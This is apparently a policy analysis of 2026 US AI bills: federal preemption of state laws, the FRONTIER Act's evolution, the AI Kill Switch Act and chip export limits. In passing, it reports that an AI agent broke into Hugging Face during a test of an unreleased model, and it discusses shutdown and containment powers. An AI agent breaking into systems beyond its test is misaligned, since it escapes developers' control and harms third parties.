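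Federal preemption can be a ceiling, which stops states from requiring more than federal law does, or a floor, which overrides only weaker state rules. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that there is a 40 percent chance of a hostile federal regulator and a 20 percent chance that no state enforces a strict law of its own. Developers would escape effective oversight 40 percent of the time under a ceiling and 8 percent of the time under a floor, if the two chances are independent. They probably are not, because the same national mood affects federal and state elections, but a floor would still leave more people able to act.

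Three versions of the Obernolte–Trahan proposal treat state laws differently. The first, a 269-page discussion draft from June 2026, would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). If Congress had passed it in December 2026, the freeze would have ended in December 2029, under the next president. States would then have regained their powers unless Congress renewed the freeze.

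The July bill covers less but has no end date. It would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* identifies the California, New York and Illinois laws as the bill's targets. States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI, and enforce general laws. Trahan may have accepted permanent preemption in return for a narrower scope. This was the better choice for a majority that expected to lose control, because a later Congress would have to pass a law to lift the preemption.

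On November 19, sixteen days after the election, Trahan published an outline that changed the federal ceiling on state laws into a floor. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that state laws more protective than the federal one would survive, and notes that she had not released the full text. The outline leaves open who would decide whether a state law is more protective, a question raised in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). If the under secretary decided, a lax one could remove a strict state law by declaring it weaker than the federal one. If courts decided, companies could keep each state law in litigation for years.

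Industry groups object that a floor would leave companies with the same patchwork of rules they have now. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, argued on December 1 that inconsistent rules are particularly expensive for small businesses. That is a weak objection to this bill, because its heaviest duties fall on companies that have spent at least $10 billion. At the same event, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, opposed a freeze. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His complaint applies more strongly to the July bill, whose bar on state duties would never expire.

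Fiefia has seen that the federal government can influence state legislation without a statute. His bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, and it died there after clearing a House committee without dissent, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Such a letter works only while the state's leaders care what this president thinks. Fiefia has since won a seat in the state Senate and plans to reintroduce his proposal.

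### Bills that fix less, or more

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would give officials much less control over which systems are covered. The energy secretary could propose a new definition of those systems, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution. Since the president can veto a joint resolution, changing the definition would be about as hard as passing a new act. This would prevent a hostile secretary from exempting most models, but also a careful one from covering a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The secretary would still be free to design the tests.

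The bill is unusual evidence because Hawley proposed to restrict a department run by his own party. A legislator worried only about the other party's officials would have no reason to do that. But he has wanted stricter AI rules than the administration has, so he may have distrusted the sitting energy secretary more than any future one.

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, relies much more on discretion. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), companies would have to remain able to shut down their systems, under rules that the Department of Homeland Security would write within 90 days. After an incident, the department could order a slowdown or shutdown, and companies that defied the order could be fined up to $20 million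 a day. A president who disliked the law could choose not to use the power to issue orders, but companies would still have to be able to shut down their systems.

The rules that the Kill Switch Act does set in statute already look doubtful. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train at American cloud prices, a threshold that would weaken over time, as SB 1047's would have. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill counts only incidents outside structured testing, and only systems that a company offers to others. It might not have covered the break-in, which began during a test of an unreleased model.

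Chip exports are the area where Congress has come closest to replacing discretion with a ban. The Commerce Department decides which advanced AI chips American companies may sell to China, and by May 2026 it had approved nearly 880,000 for Chinese buyers. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that the AI OVERWATCH Act originally gave Congress 30 days to block a licence by joint resolution, which Trump could have vetoed. A later version would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips, so a president who wanted to resume them would need Congress to act first. The change followed reports about Nvidia's customers and its chief executive's relationship with a suspected Chinese agent, according to Lau and colleagues. The Republican speaker and the Democratic leader both supported adding chip limits to the annual defence bill, and talks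 were continuing at the start of December. Republicans who vote for a ban are restricting their own president as well as the next one, and the timing suggests that they distrust how Trump's officials have used their discretion.

### The outgoing majority: unmet so far

Republican leaders have not written their AI policy into statute. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. After that, the party's attempts to override the states relied mostly on the president's December 2025 order, a White House request for legislation in March 2026, and a policy statement that the Federal Trade Commission proposed that July. A new administration could withdraw all three.

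Obernolte's bills are a partial exception. He sought preemption by statute months before the election, and in July he dropped the three-year limit. The theory predicts this of a legislator who expects his party to lose. But Mitchell (2026), in *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*, described the June draft as an answer to the White House's call for a federal standard, and Obernolte might have written the same bill even if his party's majority had been safe.

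The party did not rush to pass the bill. In September, House Democrats asked the Republican speaker to delay a recess until Congress passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). After the election, the Senate advanced a bill on energy permits and data centres by 73 votes to 25, but it had support from both parties and did not cover frontier models. On December 4, the Associated Press reported that lawmakers still had not agreed whether federal rules should override state ones. The old Congress has until January 3, so a late deal remains possible.

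The president's veto probably explains much of this inaction. Republicans are losing Congress but not the presidency, so members who want little regulation can preserve the status quo until at least January 2029 by doing nothing. Inaction cannot protect companies from state laws, however, so preemption was the one part of their policy that needed a statute.

It also needed Democratic votes, since Republicans had 53 senators, seven short of the 60 needed to end debate. Democrats might have accepted preemption in exchange for audits and incident reports before the election, but few had any reason to afterward, because they would control the agenda in January and could ask for more.

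Republicans also disagree about the policy they would be protecting. Nearly all Republican senators joined the lopsided vote against the moratorium, and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter opposing the three-year freeze.

### The incoming majority: undecided

The second prediction concerns laws that the new Congress has yet to write, and the drafts so far give mixed evidence for it. Trahan's outline would keep more of the stricter state laws outside the administration's control. According to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues, she would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when companies use AI systems to build new models. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, which would leave officials to decide only how to identify it.

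Other Democrats would give Trump's appointees new powers. Lieu's bill, the draft SAFE AI Act and the Gottheimer–Lawler bill, which all have sponsors from both parties, depend on officials who answer to the president. These Democrats evidently think the powers are worth creating even if the president might not use them.

They may also be considering whether Trump would sign a bill. He might accept a law that gives his officials discretion more readily than one that gives them orders. One analyst quoted by the Associated Press advised Democrats to align their proposals with the White House's March framework, though he doubted the result would satisfy voters. If Democrats followed that advice, divided government would produce more discretion, contrary to the pattern found in studies of older laws. A detailed bill would fit that pattern, but like the older laws, it could be aimed at either present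 or future officials.

The summer's security incidents explain some provisions better than the election does. The table of contents of the June draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), lists no emergency powers, while the July bill has seventeen pages of them. The July text is dated the 22nd, the day after OpenAI's disclosure, so the drafters had probably started earlier, but the attack would have given them a reason to keep the section. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August a co-sponsor, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, asked for further language on containing models and a committee vote in September because of the attack. An incident like this makes legislators want someone who can act at once, which favours discretion whoever is in office.

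Voters and companies were also pushing for legislation. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports that OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act and mentions a warning about capture and "regulatory moats" from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group. A leading developer can gain from permanent federal rules that displace state laws and are hard for its smaller rivals to meet.

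None of these pressures explains the switch from a ceiling to a floor very well. The attack happened in July, and the bill Trahan introduced that month still had a ceiling. Her bargaining position changed in November, when she no longer needed Obernolte to get the bill through the House. He had not signed on to the new version by the end of that month. The election's clearest effect on the bill was therefore to leave other governments free to be stricter, while the commerce secretary would presumably still choose the under secretary.
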